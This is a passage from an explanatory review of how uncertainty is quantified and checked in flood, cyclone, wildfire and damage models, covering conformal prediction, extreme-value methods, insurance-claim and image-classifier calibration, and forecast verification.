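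Modellers can do without exchangeability if they keep adjusting the margin as outcomes arrive. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, did this for three global weather models: GenCast, ECMWF's learned ensemble AIFS-ENS, and NeuralGCM, which adds learned parts to a physical core. In its simplest form, the method adds some padding to both ends of a 90% interval and updates it whenever a forecast comes due:

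after a miss, the padding grows by 0.9 × η
after a hit, it shrinks by 0.1 × η

The step size η sets how fast the padding changes. Nine hits narrow the padding as much as one miss widens it, so it stays level only if 10% of forecasts miss. Over a long enough run, the miss rate approaches 10% even if the climate or the model changes, provided the outcomes have upper and lower limits.

The team tested five-day forecasts of temperature and precipitation from 2022 to 2024, padding the intervals separately at each point on the map. Average coverage reached almost exactly 90%, usually coming within one percentage point of that level in a few days. The continuous ranked probability score hardly changed, so the correction didn't achieve this coverage by making the intervals too wide to be useful. An older statistical correction also helped, but less reliably.

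The original ensembles had lower coverage than overall on days when temperature or precipitation exceeded the 95th percentile for the place and date. The correction raised coverage on these days on average but left it below the target, especially for heavy precipitation. Asch and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't apply to such a selection of days. One reason for the shortfall may be that the update rule shrinks the padding during a quiet spell and increases it only after a miss, so the padding may be smallest when a storm arrives. The team also checked most of the forecasts against the reconstructed weather used to train the models, which is an easier test than comparing them with rain gauges.

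### Rare floods need long records

For 99.9% coverage with 999 held-out cases, the rank k is 1,000 × 0.999 = 999, so the margin is the largest error. With 998 cases, k still rounds up to 999, but there are only 998 errors, so the margin is infinite by convention. An infinite interval contains every outcome, so the guarantee still holds, but the forecast is useless.

Annual records are too short to set limits for very rare floods. An upper limit for the Kamp River's highest annual flow, set at the level of the 500-year flood, would need 499 held-out years, but the record has only 71. Daily forecasts provide more cases, but even a high coverage percentage allows failures more often than a reader might expect. A 99.9% interval for daily flow should fail about once every 2.7 years, and a 99.99% interval about once every 27 years.

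Pasche and colleagues get finite margins by extrapolating from the largest errors. They take the top 5% of held-out errors and fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a curve that under mild conditions approximates the tail of almost any distribution. The margin is then:

u + (σ/ξ) × [(0.05/α)^ξ − 1]

Here u is the error that 5% of cases exceed, σ sets the scale of the tail, and ξ sets how slowly the tail decays. For a river where u is 20 cubic metres per second and σ is 10, the margin needed for 99.99% coverage is 106 if ξ is 0.1, 143 if it is 0.2 and 202 if it is 0.3. With 1,000 held-out cases, the team has only 50 errors from which to estimate σ and ξ, so it calculates a confidence interval for the margin and uses the upper end.

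They tested the method on the Aare at Bern, where floods have caused some of Switzerland's worst damage. Several models predicted the next day's flow from the previous ten days of rain and upstream flow. They trained the models on data from 1939 to 1951, used the next ten years for calibration and tested on the following 38. At the 99.99% level, the basic conformal method gave infinite intervals. At somewhat lower levels, its intervals were finite but had worse coverage than those of the uncorrected models. The extreme version gave finite intervals at every level and met its coverage target with all the models.

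The test is weak at the highest level, where one would expect only 1.4 misses in 38 years. A method that missed twice as often as it should would still have about a 23% chance of missing at most once. The team also left out all data after 1999 because of a major shift in the river's behaviour, so the test cannot measure how well the method works when such a shift occurs.

Extrapolation also weakens the guarantee. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the method's coverage as asymptotic and dependent on certain assumptions. If they hold, coverage approaches the target as the number of held-out cases grows, but it may fall short with any finite number. Pasche and colleagues accept this weaker guarantee in order to extrapolate beyond the data. In their simulations, the recommended version nearly always met the coverage target, though its intervals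 were often wider than necessary.

### Several gauges at once

If ten river gauges each have a 90% interval and their errors are independent, all ten intervals hold only 35% of the time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Topology-Aware Conformal Prediction for Stream Networks*, instead build one region that should contain the outcomes at all the sites together. They first turn the errors at every site into a single score:

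score = eᵀ A e

The list e holds the errors, and the matrix A lowers the score for combinations of errors that tend to occur together. As in split conformal prediction, the method then takes a high quantile of the held-out scores and includes every combination of outcomes that scores below it. The team can also adjust the target over time, much as Asch and colleagues do.

To build A, Zhang and colleagues combine correlations estimated from past errors with correlations estimated from the map of the network. In the map-based estimate, two sites are correlated only if water flows from one to the other, and the correlation weakens with distance. Using past errors alone gave regions that were too small. With 100 calibration cases and no adjustment over time, adding the network raised coverage from below 87% to above the 95% target.

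That result comes from 12 traffic sensors on a Californian freeway. The other test used stream-network data simulated with the same flow model that the method assumes. Neither test involved a river gauge. In a real basin, one storm can hit two valleys whose streams never meet. The map-based estimate treats the errors in those valleys as unrelated, so the method would have to learn the connection from past errors.

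### What a band on a flood map tells a planner

*Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* applies split conformal prediction to flash floods in Himachal Pradesh. The team trained models to distinguish places that flooded between 2018 and 2022 from places that did not, using features such as elevation, slope and average rainfall. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing, then tested the models again on the 2023 monsoon, when floods killed 404 people in the state.

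The outcome here is a label, "flood" or "no flood", so the method produces a set of labels instead of a range. The error at a held-out point is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. The usual rank gives a threshold q, and the set for a new place includes every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. A set with both labels means that the model can't rule out either. The target was 90%, and these are the results for 2023:

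| Susceptibility class | Model's flood probability | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | below 0.30 | 96.3% |
| Moderate | 0.30–0.50 | 60.9% |
| High | 0.50–0.70 | 45.3% |
| Very High | above 0.70 | 59.3% |
| All points | | 82.9% |

The many low-risk points keep the average coverage up. Under the team's formula, the sets in the Very High class can only have contained the label "flood". A threshold loose enough to add "no flood" to those sets would also have put both labels in every Moderate and High set, giving those two classes 100% coverage. So about four in ten of the Very High points had no recorded flood in 2023.

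The team blames errors in the flood labels, because satellite radar can mistake wet soil or mountain shadow for water. These errors may explain why coverage differs between classes, but not why overall coverage falls short. If the labels had been just as unreliable in the calibration years, the threshold would already have reflected that, so either the floods or the labelling errors must have been different in 2023.

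The calibration points also do not represent the whole mapped area. The team chose five non-flood points for every flood point and kept them at least a kilometre from any flood point. The calibration data therefore exclude dry ground close to a flood, which the map covers and which is probably the hardest to classify.

The map shows planners a band around each flood probability, with lower and upper bounds derived from q. The guarantee applies to the set of labels, not to this band. Nobody can observe a place's true flood probability, so nobody can count how often the bands contain it. The same threshold is used across the whole state, so a narrow band in a particular valley results from the model's output there, not from a finding that its local errors are small.

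The team nevertheless recommends immediate action, such as reinforcing bridges, where susceptibility is Very High and the band is narrower than 0.15. Where the band is wider, it recommends monitoring. The paper's priority table puts about 1,200 km² in the immediate-action group, but elsewhere the paper gives 4,409 km², which is the entire Very High area. The scores are useful for ranking: in 2023, one of the models scored a random flood point above a random non-flood point 89% of the time. A planner could reasonably use them to decide which bridges to inspect first, but a narrow band is a poor reason to reinforce a bridge without inspecting it.

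The team also interprets the band's width as epistemic uncertainty and suggests collecting more data where the band is wide. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, October 2026) gives reason to doubt this interpretation. It treats conformal prediction as a measure of total uncertainty, which combines chance with lack of knowledge. A set with both labels may mean that a place floods in half of all years, or that the training data included nowhere like it. More data would help mainly in the second case.

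Zargarbashi and colleagues find a sign of epistemic uncertainty by comparing split with full conformal prediction, which holds no data out. The full method gives the new case each possible label in turn, retrains the model with that case included, and keeps the label if it then fits well enough. Where data are scarce, the model bends easily towards any label, including wrong ones. For a Bayesian model, the team proves that:

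rise in a label's probability = variance between plausible models ÷ their average probability

If three equally plausible models put the chance of a flood at 20%, 50% and 80%, the average is 50% and the variance is 0.06. Training on one flood at that place would raise the probability by 12 percentage points, to 62%. If all three models had put the chance at 50%, the probability would stay at 50% after the same training.

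The difference in size between the full and split sets is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty because a label is either in a set or out of it, so the difference misses smaller changes. The rise in probability works better. In many of the team's tests, on images and on networks of linked documents, it identified wrong predictions about as well as the best existing measures. However, it requires retraining the model for every label at every place. A map of Himachal Pradesh with 30-metre cells would need more than 100 million retrainings unless modellers found a shortcut.

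## How is uncertainty estimated in models of damage?

Damage models that predict losses often learn from insurance claims, which have imprecise locations and unreliable dates. Those that classify damage from photographs learn from labels assigned by people who looked at similar pictures, usually without visiting the building.

### Damage curves

The Army Corps table that converts water depth into a damage ratio is a depth-damage curve. Modellers use similar curves for other hazards. Salvaña (2025), in *Multi-Hazard Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Damage Prediction*, gives the usual formula for the damage from one event:

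damage = Σ value of asset × f(hazard at that asset)

The curve f gives a number between 0 and 1. For tropical cyclones, a widely used curve is:

f = v³ / (1 + v³), where v = (wind speed − threshold) / (half-loss speed − threshold)

Winds below the threshold do no damage, and at the half-loss speed a building loses half its value. If the threshold is 25 m/s and the half-loss speed is 75 m/s, the building loses 11% of its value in a 50 m/s wind. The loss would be 20% if the half-loss speed were 65 m/s, and 7% if it were 85 m/s.

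Modellers build damage curves from expert opinion, simulations of buildings or records of past damage. A single curve gives one value for each wind speed or water depth, so it leaves out uncertainty about its own parameters and differences in damage between houses flooded to the same depth. Some curves give the share of value lost, while others give the probability of damage. A result of 20% could therefore mean that every house loses a fifth of its value or that one house in five is a total loss. The average loss is the same in both cases, but homeowners face very different risks.

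### Learning from insurance claims

The US federal flood insurance programme has published about 2.5 million claims. Salas, Saha and Ravela (2022), in *Learning Inter-Annual Flood Loss Risk Models From Historical Flood Insurance Claims*, used them to train several models that predict the payment for damage to a building. One was a Gaussian process, which predicts a bell curve of possible payments for each claim. The curve is narrow if the training data contain many similar claims and wide if they contain few. A bell curve suits payments poorly because it allows negative values and gives very little probability to exceptionally large losses.

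Boosted decision trees, which predict a single amount, gave the best results in 11 counties with many claims. The team then used a Burr distribution, which has a long upper tail, to correct the predictions so that their overall distribution was closer to that of the actual payments. An insurer could use the corrected predictions to estimate how many claims will exceed $100,000, but they don't provide a range for any particular house.

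The average claim lacks about seven of its 40 fields, and in some claims the recorded flood date is earlier than the construction date. The team moved those construction dates back by 100 years. It labelled missing categories as missing, but filled each missing number or date with a single estimate, which the models then treated as a recorded value. Filling those gaps several times with different values, and training on each version, would have carried some of the uncertainty into the predictions.

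A model trained only on claims can estimate the size of a payment but not the chance that a claim occurs. An insurer needs both, because the expected cost is the probability of a claim multiplied by the average payment. *DELUGE* estimates the chance of at least one claim from flooding caused by heavy rain, for each day and each square of about 1.2 km. It covers 100 areas of the United States that together produced about 81% of such claims from 2017 to 2022.

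The team first had to decide when and where each flood happened. It accepted the reported date if more than 10 mm of rain fell in one hour on that day. Otherwise, it searched the three days before and after, and moved the claim to the day with the heaviest hour of rain if that hour exceeded 10 mm. If no day qualified, it discarded the claim. It kept the reported date for 81.1% of claims, changed it for 12.9% and discarded the other 6.0%.

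The public records hide addresses and give only a census tract, a ZIP code and a coarse grid cell. The team took the area where these three overlap, which had a median size of 1.7 km². It marked every square touching that area as having a claim, with a weight that reflects how precisely the claim is located:

weight = area of one square ÷ area where the claim could be (at most 1)

A claim located to within 1.7 km² gets a weight of about 0.8, and one located to within 7.7 km², the mean area, gets 0.18. Overlapping claims raise a square's weight, so a square covered by two claims with weights of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75.

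The location weights stop vague claims from dominating the training. The date rule, however, moves claims to rainy days and deletes those without heavy rain. In both the training and test data, this makes rainfall, the model's most important input, look like a better predictor than it is. Some of the deleted claims may also have been real floods, since the rainfall record is less reliable for small, violent storms.

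The model's outputs can't be used directly as probabilities either. The team trained it with the focal loss, a modified logarithmic score:

−(1 − p)² × ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The factor (1 − p)² makes training concentrate on cases the model gets badly wrong, which helps when only 0.25% of cases have a claim. But the focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If the true chance of a claim is 0.25%, the average penalty, ignoring the location weights, is lowest when the model outputs about 10%.

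This distortion doesn't affect the ranking. In areas held back from training, the 0.1% of cases that the model rated highest accounted for 19% of those with claims and 62% of the money. An insurer could use the ranking to decide where to send claims adjusters first, but would have to recalibrate the outputs before using them to set prices.

### Treating every part of the formula as uncertain

Salvaña keeps the damage formula but replaces its fixed numbers with probability distributions in a Bayesian hierarchical model with three levels. At the data level, the recorded damage from a storm is the formula's result plus a random error. The process level describes how hazards, asset values and vulnerability vary from place to place. The parameter level contains distributions for the unknown numbers, such as those that set the shape of the curve, and data from past storms narrow these distributions.

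To predict the damage from a new storm, the modeller draws one set of parameters, calculates the total damage and adds a random error. Repeating this thousands of times gives a predictive distribution. One earlier Bayesian loss model, from 2021, covers residential floods. Salas and colleagues say it was based on 1,812 observations.

Salvaña fitted the new model to tropical cyclone damage in the Philippines from 1952 to 2020 and tested it on storms from 2020 to 2022. Its error was 61% lower than a single-hazard model's and 80% lower than a deterministic benchmark's. Salvaña puts these improvements at $0.8 billion and $2 billion, which implies a remaining error of about $0.5 billion. The new model differs from the benchmark in several ways, including its use of rainfall as well as wind, so the improvement can't be attributed to probabilities alone. The error figures also don't measure how often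 the actual damage fell inside the predicted range, and such a short test period would be a weak check of that.

Wildfire models are further behind on damage. Headwaters Economics' *2025 Wildfire Risk Indices Part 2 Gaps and Opportunities* (2025) found that models that can cover the whole United States are imprecise about buildings, while models of how fire spreads from house to house are not ready for wide use. UL Research Institutes (2026), a safety research organisation, reported on an exercise comparing wildfire risk models. According to EconoTimes' *UL Report Finds Gaps in Wildfire Models’ Community Risk Assessments* (2026), participants combined about 28 models into 20 systems and applied them to two partly synthetic landscapes, a forest and a prairie, each 5 km by 5 km. The systems were better developed for fire spread than for economic losses or harm to communities.

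The organisers did not score or rank the systems because they had no true outcome to compare them with. The report recommends ensembles of several models. The spread of such an ensemble would show how much the models disagree, but checking whether the spread is wide enough would require real fires with recorded losses.

### Why an image classifier can be confident and wrong

After a disaster, a classifier looks at a picture of a building or street and gives each damage class a score, z. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

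probability of class i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for severe, moderate and mild damage become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling all three scores keeps the damage levels in the same order but raises the probability of severe damage to 87%.

Classifiers usually train on the logarithmic score, which is proper, so training on unlimited pictures would favour accurate probabilities. But a large network with only a few thousand pictures can learn to classify nearly all of them correctly. It can then keep reducing its penalty by enlarging the scores it gives the classes, which pushes its confidence towards 100%. New pictures also get inflated scores, including those it misclassifies. And the probabilities must add up to 100% across the damage classes even when a tree hides the house.

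Yang, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this overconfidence in *DamageArbiter*, using 2,556 street-view pictures of Horseshoe Beach, Florida, taken after Hurricane Milton in 2024. People had labelled the damage in each picture as mild, moderate or severe. The best model trained on pictures alone matched 74.33% of the labels. The team counted an error as overconfident if the model gave the wrong class at least 40 percentage points more probability than the right one, for example 70% for severe and 25% for moderate when the label was moderate. Of the model's errors, 70.58% (about 460 pictures) were overconfident.

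The team's combined system adds a second model, which uses a description of the damage written by GPT-4o-mini as well as the picture. When the two models disagree, the system uses a simple statistical rule to choose between them. When they agree, as they did on 2,041 pictures, it keeps their answer and reports the second model's probabilities. Only 16.45% of the combined system's errors, or about 100 pictures, were overconfident, and accuracy rose slightly to 75.85%.

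Much of that improvement comes from the choice of probabilities. The second model had no overconfident errors, so when both models gave the same wrong answer, the system gave it too, but with less confidence. The lower confidence is still useful to someone choosing which buildings to inspect. But the measure is calculated only from wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether a model has too little confidence in its right ones. For example, a useless classifier that gave every picture probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33% would have no overconfident errors.

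### When the labels disagree

These error rates are calculated by assuming that the human labels are correct. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by comparing labels from drone and satellite pictures of the same 15,814 buildings after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. Annotators used the same damage scale for both. The labels disagreed for at least 29.02% of the buildings even when the satellite picture was chosen to best match the drone label, and for 32% when it was the one taken closest in time to the drone flight.

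The satellite labels generally showed less damage than the drone labels, although both gave similar numbers of destroyed buildings. Drone pictures are more detailed, with pixels a few centimetres wide compared with 30–80 cm for satellites, but the drone labels may still be wrong. Floodwater can ruin the inside of a house without leaving a mark visible from above, and the team had no ground inspections to check the labels against.

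Labels from different satellite pictures of the same building disagreed in only 7.4% of comparisons. Reviewers had looked at all the pictures of each building together, which probably made the labels more consistent. Even without that review, agreement between similar pictures wouldn't show that the labels were correct, because the pictures may all miss the same damage.

A classifier trained on damage labels from satellite images learns to predict which label an annotator would choose. If it is calibrated against those labels, a 90% probability of "no damage" means that annotators would choose that label for nine out of ten such buildings. Inspectors on the ground might find damage in far more than one in ten of them.

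Some label scales include a class for doubt, but researchers don't always preserve it. The guidelines of Copernicus, the European Earth observation programme, include a "possibly damaged" class. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, argue that this class describes uncertainty rather than a physical condition, and shouldn't be treated as equal to the other classes. They cite a suggestion to relabel such buildings as intact. Relabelling them would record an annotator's doubt as a definite answer and make a classifier trained on satellite images more likely to underestimate damage.

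Manzini and colleagues want calibrated models whose ranges contain the label that a ground inspector would give. Calibrating such a model requires records of ground inspections, which agencies often cannot share for privacy reasons. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, people misjudged damage in drone pictures of Lake Charles, Louisiana, which led to the demolition of houses that could have been repaired. A classifier trained on labels from such assessments could learn to repeat the mistakes.

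### Judging a house by its street

Damage tends to cluster, so a classifier can do well by using the neighbouring buildings. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, tested nine models on xBD, the main public collection of satellite pictures from before and after disasters. For 80% of the test buildings, at least three-quarters of the neighbours within about 30 metres had the same damage level. All nine models missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings surrounded by mostly intact ones. Such buildings made up only 1.3% of the test set, so missing them hardly affected the overall scores.

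The team tested whether the surroundings caused the errors by digitally moving buildings to new neighbourhoods without changing the buildings' pixels. Outside flood events, the seven models in this test classified 73–87% of intact buildings as damaged when they were placed among heavily damaged ones. The models detected only 11–23% of damaged buildings moved to intact neighbourhoods. When the team erased a building and left only its damaged surroundings, the models still classified 56–89% of the empty sites as damaged.

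A separate model that was given only the building and a thin rim around it still classified 90–91% of the moved damaged buildings as damaged, and only 4–5% of the moved intact ones. Pasting had therefore not made the buildings look too odd for a model to classify. The evidence of damage was in the building's own pixels, and the other models gave it too little weight.

The model that ignored a building's neighbours completely had a lower overall score than a similar model that used the surroundings, so leaving them out is not a solution. In floods, the surroundings help determine the correct label, because the xBD scale counts water around a building as damage. But a confidence score based partly on the street may be calibrated on average and still be far too high for a house whose damage differs from its neighbours'. Such differences are more common in some disasters than in others. After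 the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, 43% of the damaged buildings that the team studied in the town of İslahiye stood among intact neighbours, compared with 10% in the non-flood events of xBD.

Guo and colleagues reduce the problem by combining an existing model with two others. One takes only the building as input, and the other is trained on images with swapped surroundings. They multiply the three models' probabilities and choose the class with the highest product. This reduced by 40–69% the number of intact buildings that were classified as damaged because their neighbourhood was damaged. They use the product only to choose a class, and it would be misleading as a measure of confidence. If three models each gave an 80% chance of damage, the combined probability would exceed 98%, which would be justified only if the models relied on independent evidence.

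### Why shared errors do not cancel in a total

An aid agency may care more about the total damage in a district than about any one house. Errors for individual buildings can cancel in a total, with some estimates too high and others too low, but only to the extent that the errors are independent. If each building's estimated damage ratio has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two buildings have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average over n buildings is:

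σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term under the root shrinks as the number of buildings grows, but the first does not. With σ at 30 percentage points, the error of the average, also in percentage points, is:

| Correlation between errors | 100 buildings | 10,000 buildings | 1,000,000 buildings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

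For 10,000 houses worth $300,000 each, an error of 0.3 percentage points is $9 million and an error of 9.5 percentage points is about $285 million. With a correlation of 0.1, adding another 990,000 houses would barely reduce the error in the average.

Damage models have many sources of error that affect multiple estimates at once. If a cyclone damage curve uses the wrong wind speed for the point at which half a property's value is lost, every estimate based on the curve shifts in the same direction. Satellite images can fail to show the same kind of damage across a whole city, and a classifier that relies on neighbouring buildings can misjudge several houses on a street together.

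A simulation can include a shared error by drawing one damage curve at random in each run and applying it to every house. A hierarchical model does the same with parameters that all places share. If the simulation instead draws a new curve for each house, it treats the errors as independent. In the example with 10,000 houses and a correlation of 0.1, this would make the range for the total about 30 times too narrow.

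Estimating the correlation takes data from many disasters, because all the houses in one hurricane may share the same error. The comparison of drone and satellite labels covers 15,814 buildings but only three hurricanes, and 90% of the buildings come from Hurricane Ian.

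## How can one tell whether the stated uncertainty is right?

Analysts have to compare many forecasts with what happened after each one, because a 30% chance of a flood allows for either outcome and a single event can't show whether the forecast was right. A model may pass or fail this test depending on how they group the forecasts.

### A reliability table

Suppose a model has stated the chance of a flood at a river gauge on 1,000 occasions. An analyst sorts the forecasts by stated chance and counts the floods in each group:

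| Stated chance | Forecasts | Floods expected | Floods that happened | Observed frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 56 | 7% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 21 | 21% |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 21 | 35% |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 28 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 126 | 126 | 12.6% |

When the model gave a 90% chance of a flood, one followed only 70% of the time, and when it gave a 5% chance, one followed 7% of the time. These errors cancel exactly in the totals, so checking only the average would miss them.

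A reliability diagram plots how often an event happened against its stated chance. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and a point below it means the event happened less often than stated. An overconfident model's points typically lie above the diagonal at low stated chances and below it at high ones. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) treats any curve below the diagonal as overconfident, although a model that forecasts too many storms would also produce such a curve.

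Small groups of forecasts are an unreliable test of calibration. If the model had issued only ten forecasts of 90%, seven or fewer would come true about 7% of the time even with perfect calibration. The thunderstorm team starts with 101 narrow groups and merges them until each has enough forecasts.

The calibration error summarizes the table as the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts. Here it is 3.4 percentage points. The average is low because 80% of the forecasts are in the first row, where the gap is only two points. The gap is 20 points for the 90% warnings, which are the most likely to start an evacuation.

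### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated chance and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It is a proper scoring rule, and lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.094. A forecaster who said 12.6% every time would score 0.110, despite being perfectly calibrated.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, split scores into three parts, which for this table are:

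score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration
0.0940 = 0.1101 − 0.0194 + 0.0033

Uncertainty is the score of the constant 12.6% forecast. Discrimination is the improvement from separating dangerous days from safe ones, and miscalibration is the penalty for attaching the wrong percentages to them. Replacing the stated chances with 7%, 21%, 35% and 70% would remove the miscalibration but improve the score by only about 3%, so a good Brier score is weak evidence that the 90% warnings are sound.

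### Coverage, histograms and spread

For a quantity such as water depth, the simplest test is coverage, the share of observed values that fall within the predicted intervals. In *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products*, a set of guidelines for making maps from satellite data, Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026) recommend checking coverage at many levels from 10% to 90%. They also divide each error by the predicted standard deviation. The results should have a standard deviation of 1. If it is 1.5, the errors are typically one and a half times as large as predicted.

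The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the probability a forecast gave to an outcome at or below the one that occurred. If a forecast gave the river an 85% chance of staying at or below 17 feet and it peaked at 17 feet, the PIT value is 0.85. Over many calibrated forecasts, the histogram of PIT values is flat between 0 and 1.

A rank histogram is the equivalent check for an ensemble. It is built by counting how many members fall below each outcome. With 49 members there are 50 possible ranks, and each should occur 2% of the time. A U shape means the outcome lies outside the ensemble too often because the members are too close together, while a dome means they are too far apart. If only the last rank is too common, the outcome exceeds every member too often and the forecasts are too low.

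Forecasters also compare an ensemble's spread with the error of its average, which should be about equal over many forecasts. This comparison can also hide a failure. Suppose an ensemble always has a spread of 2 feet, but its typical error is 1 foot on nine days out of ten and 5.6 feet on the tenth, when a storm passes. The root-mean-square error over all days is about 2 feet, which matches the spread, but on stormy days the spread is only about a third of what it should be.

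### Testing the extremes

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary forecaster whose forecasts are wrong every day but still produce a flat PIT histogram. Each day, the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to blend the correct bell curve equally with a copy shifted one standard deviation up or one shifted the same distance down. Over many days, the upward and downward errors cancel.

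Allen and colleagues test forecasts of extremes by looking only above a high threshold, such as a river level of 20 feet. They compare the number of times the river exceeded 20 feet with the sum of the stated probabilities that it would. Then, for the floods above 20 feet, they calculate PIT values from the part of each forecast above that level. A model can get the number of floods right and their severity wrong, or the reverse. Their formal definition requires both checks to hold as the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome, but the threshold passes the largest recorded flood long before that.

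*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that judging forecasts only on disasters favours anyone who predicts a catastrophe every day, because false alarms never count. Wessel and colleagues' results for the heat records of 2022 therefore need some care in interpretation, since even a calibrated ensemble would do badly on days chosen because they were exceptionally hot.

Biegert and colleagues show that the choice of score can change which model does better. They compared single-valued forecasts of record heat, cold and wind in 2022 from three learned models and ECMWF's physics-based model. The physics-based model tended to do better when they scored only the records that occurred, but the learned models generally did better on scores that also count false alarms. The learned models forecast records too rarely, while the physics-based model forecast them more often and was more often wrong.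 The scores that count false alarms aren't neutral either, since one of them penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by scoring ensembles on every day, whether or not a record fell. Four learned ensembles beat ECMWF's on heat and cold records at almost every forecast length, including records broken by a wide margin, but their advantage on wind shrank for the more extreme records. Even the ensembles with better scores sometimes gave probabilities that added up to more or fewer records than occurred. The team also re-examined single-valued forecasts from 2020 and found that changing only the dataset treated as the truth could reverse the ranking of models.

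### The 178 cyclones

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, an October 2026 evaluation by researchers at the French institute Inria and the insurer AXA, applies several of these tests to tropical cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots. The team ran GenCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 on 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, and used archived forecasts from FGN and an updated GenCast for 53 storms from 2025. The benchmark for both sets of storms was ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

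A tracking program looked for each storm in every ensemble member. The team blurred the positions it found into a probability map, then took the negative logarithm of the probability density at the storm's actual position. It scored a storm only if at least ten members of every model contained it at five or more forecast times, which left 41 of the storms from 2025:

| Model | Members containing the storm | Average track score (lower is better) | Storms on which it beat ECMWF's ensemble |
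| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGN | 78.9% | 12.13 | about 90% |
| GenCast | 78.0% | 12.55 | 78% |
| ECMWF's ensemble | 66.2% | 13.06 | – |

The score is a logarithm, so FGN's lead of 0.93 means that it typically gave the storm's true position about 2.5 times the probability density that ECMWF's ensemble did. The margins were smaller for the earlier storms. GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 68% of the 106 that qualified and FourCastNet 3 on 58%.

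The learned models did less well on wind. At short and medium forecast lengths, FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds of the 2025 storms, whereas the average error of ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10%. The team also drew rank histograms for the strongest wind at each place over the whole forecast. Those for FGN and GenCast were U-shaped, with the larger excess at the last rank, so the ensembles were too narrow and their forecast winds too weak. The histogram for ECMWF's ensemble was dome-shaped, which means the ensemble had too much spread.

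At long forecast lengths all three histograms were nearly flat, but this is limited evidence that the stated uncertainty was right for storms, because most of the storms had died out by then and the models were mainly forecasting ordinary wind.

The reference data also affect these results. In the 2021–2023 comparison, ECMWF's ensemble appeared to forecast winds that were too strong, but the team checked it against reconstructed weather known to understate the peak winds of cyclones, so the error is probably in the reference data.

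The evaluation also includes only storms that formed. The track score ignores ensemble members without a matching storm, so it would not penalize a model that produced too many cyclones. The team acknowledges that testing the stated chance of a cyclone would require periods when none occurred. For an insurer or emergency manager, the results support using FGN's tracks more than its range of wind speeds.

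### Why random test points flatter a map

For maps, a poor choice of test points can make all of these checks misleading. Two points 30 metres apart on a floodplain usually flood to a similar depth. If an analyst picks test points at random, nearly every one has a close neighbour in the training data, and a model that copies the nearest known point will look accurate. But the map also covers valleys with no known points, where copying doesn't work.

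*RainCheck* (2026) measures the effect for daily rainfall in Bangladesh. The team gave a model only the weather station and the date. It explained 19% of the variation in the next day's rain when the test records were chosen at random, but only 8% when they came from later dates. At stations absent from its training data, it did slightly worse than forecasting the average. For each test record, the random split left about 80% of the other stations' records from the same day in the training data, so the model could learn whether that day had been wet.

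Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, cite a map of forest biomass in central Africa that explained between 14% and 53% of the variation, depending on the test. Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, found that results also depended on the test in a case closer to hazard risk. Their models of storm outages on the US East Coast did well on random splits of the data but often failed to beat a simple baseline when whole states or whole storms were held out.

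If a modeller sets the width of the uncertainty intervals from errors at points close to the training data, the intervals will be too narrow everywhere else.

The usual remedy is to hold out whole areas. *DELUGE* holds out squares 75 km across, and *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* divides its 460 small watersheds into five compact blocks and tests on one block at a time. Some statisticians object that testing on distant blocks can exaggerate the errors users will meet, because if the training points are spread evenly over the map, no place on it is far from one.

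Linnenbrink and colleagues accept both criticisms. They propose measuring how far each place on the map is from its nearest training point, then choosing test points with a similar range of distances. That seems the right principle, because the test then matches how the map is used. A simpler option is to report both results as bounds on the true performance, as *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) does.

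### Counting 100-year floods

No choice of test points helps much if the event is very rare. A 40-year record from one gauge should contain, on average, 0.4 floods above the 100-year level. The table below shows how many such floods should occur, at least 95% of the time, if a model has that level right. The last column gives the chance that the same check would pass a bad model, one whose "100-year flood" is really a 50-year flood, with a 2% chance each year.

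| Record | Floods expected | Range for a sound model | Chance that the bad model passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gauge, 40 years | 0.4 | 0–2 | 95% |
| 1 gauge, 100 years | 1 | 0–3 | 86% |
| 25 gauges, 40 years each | 10 | 4–16 | 22% |
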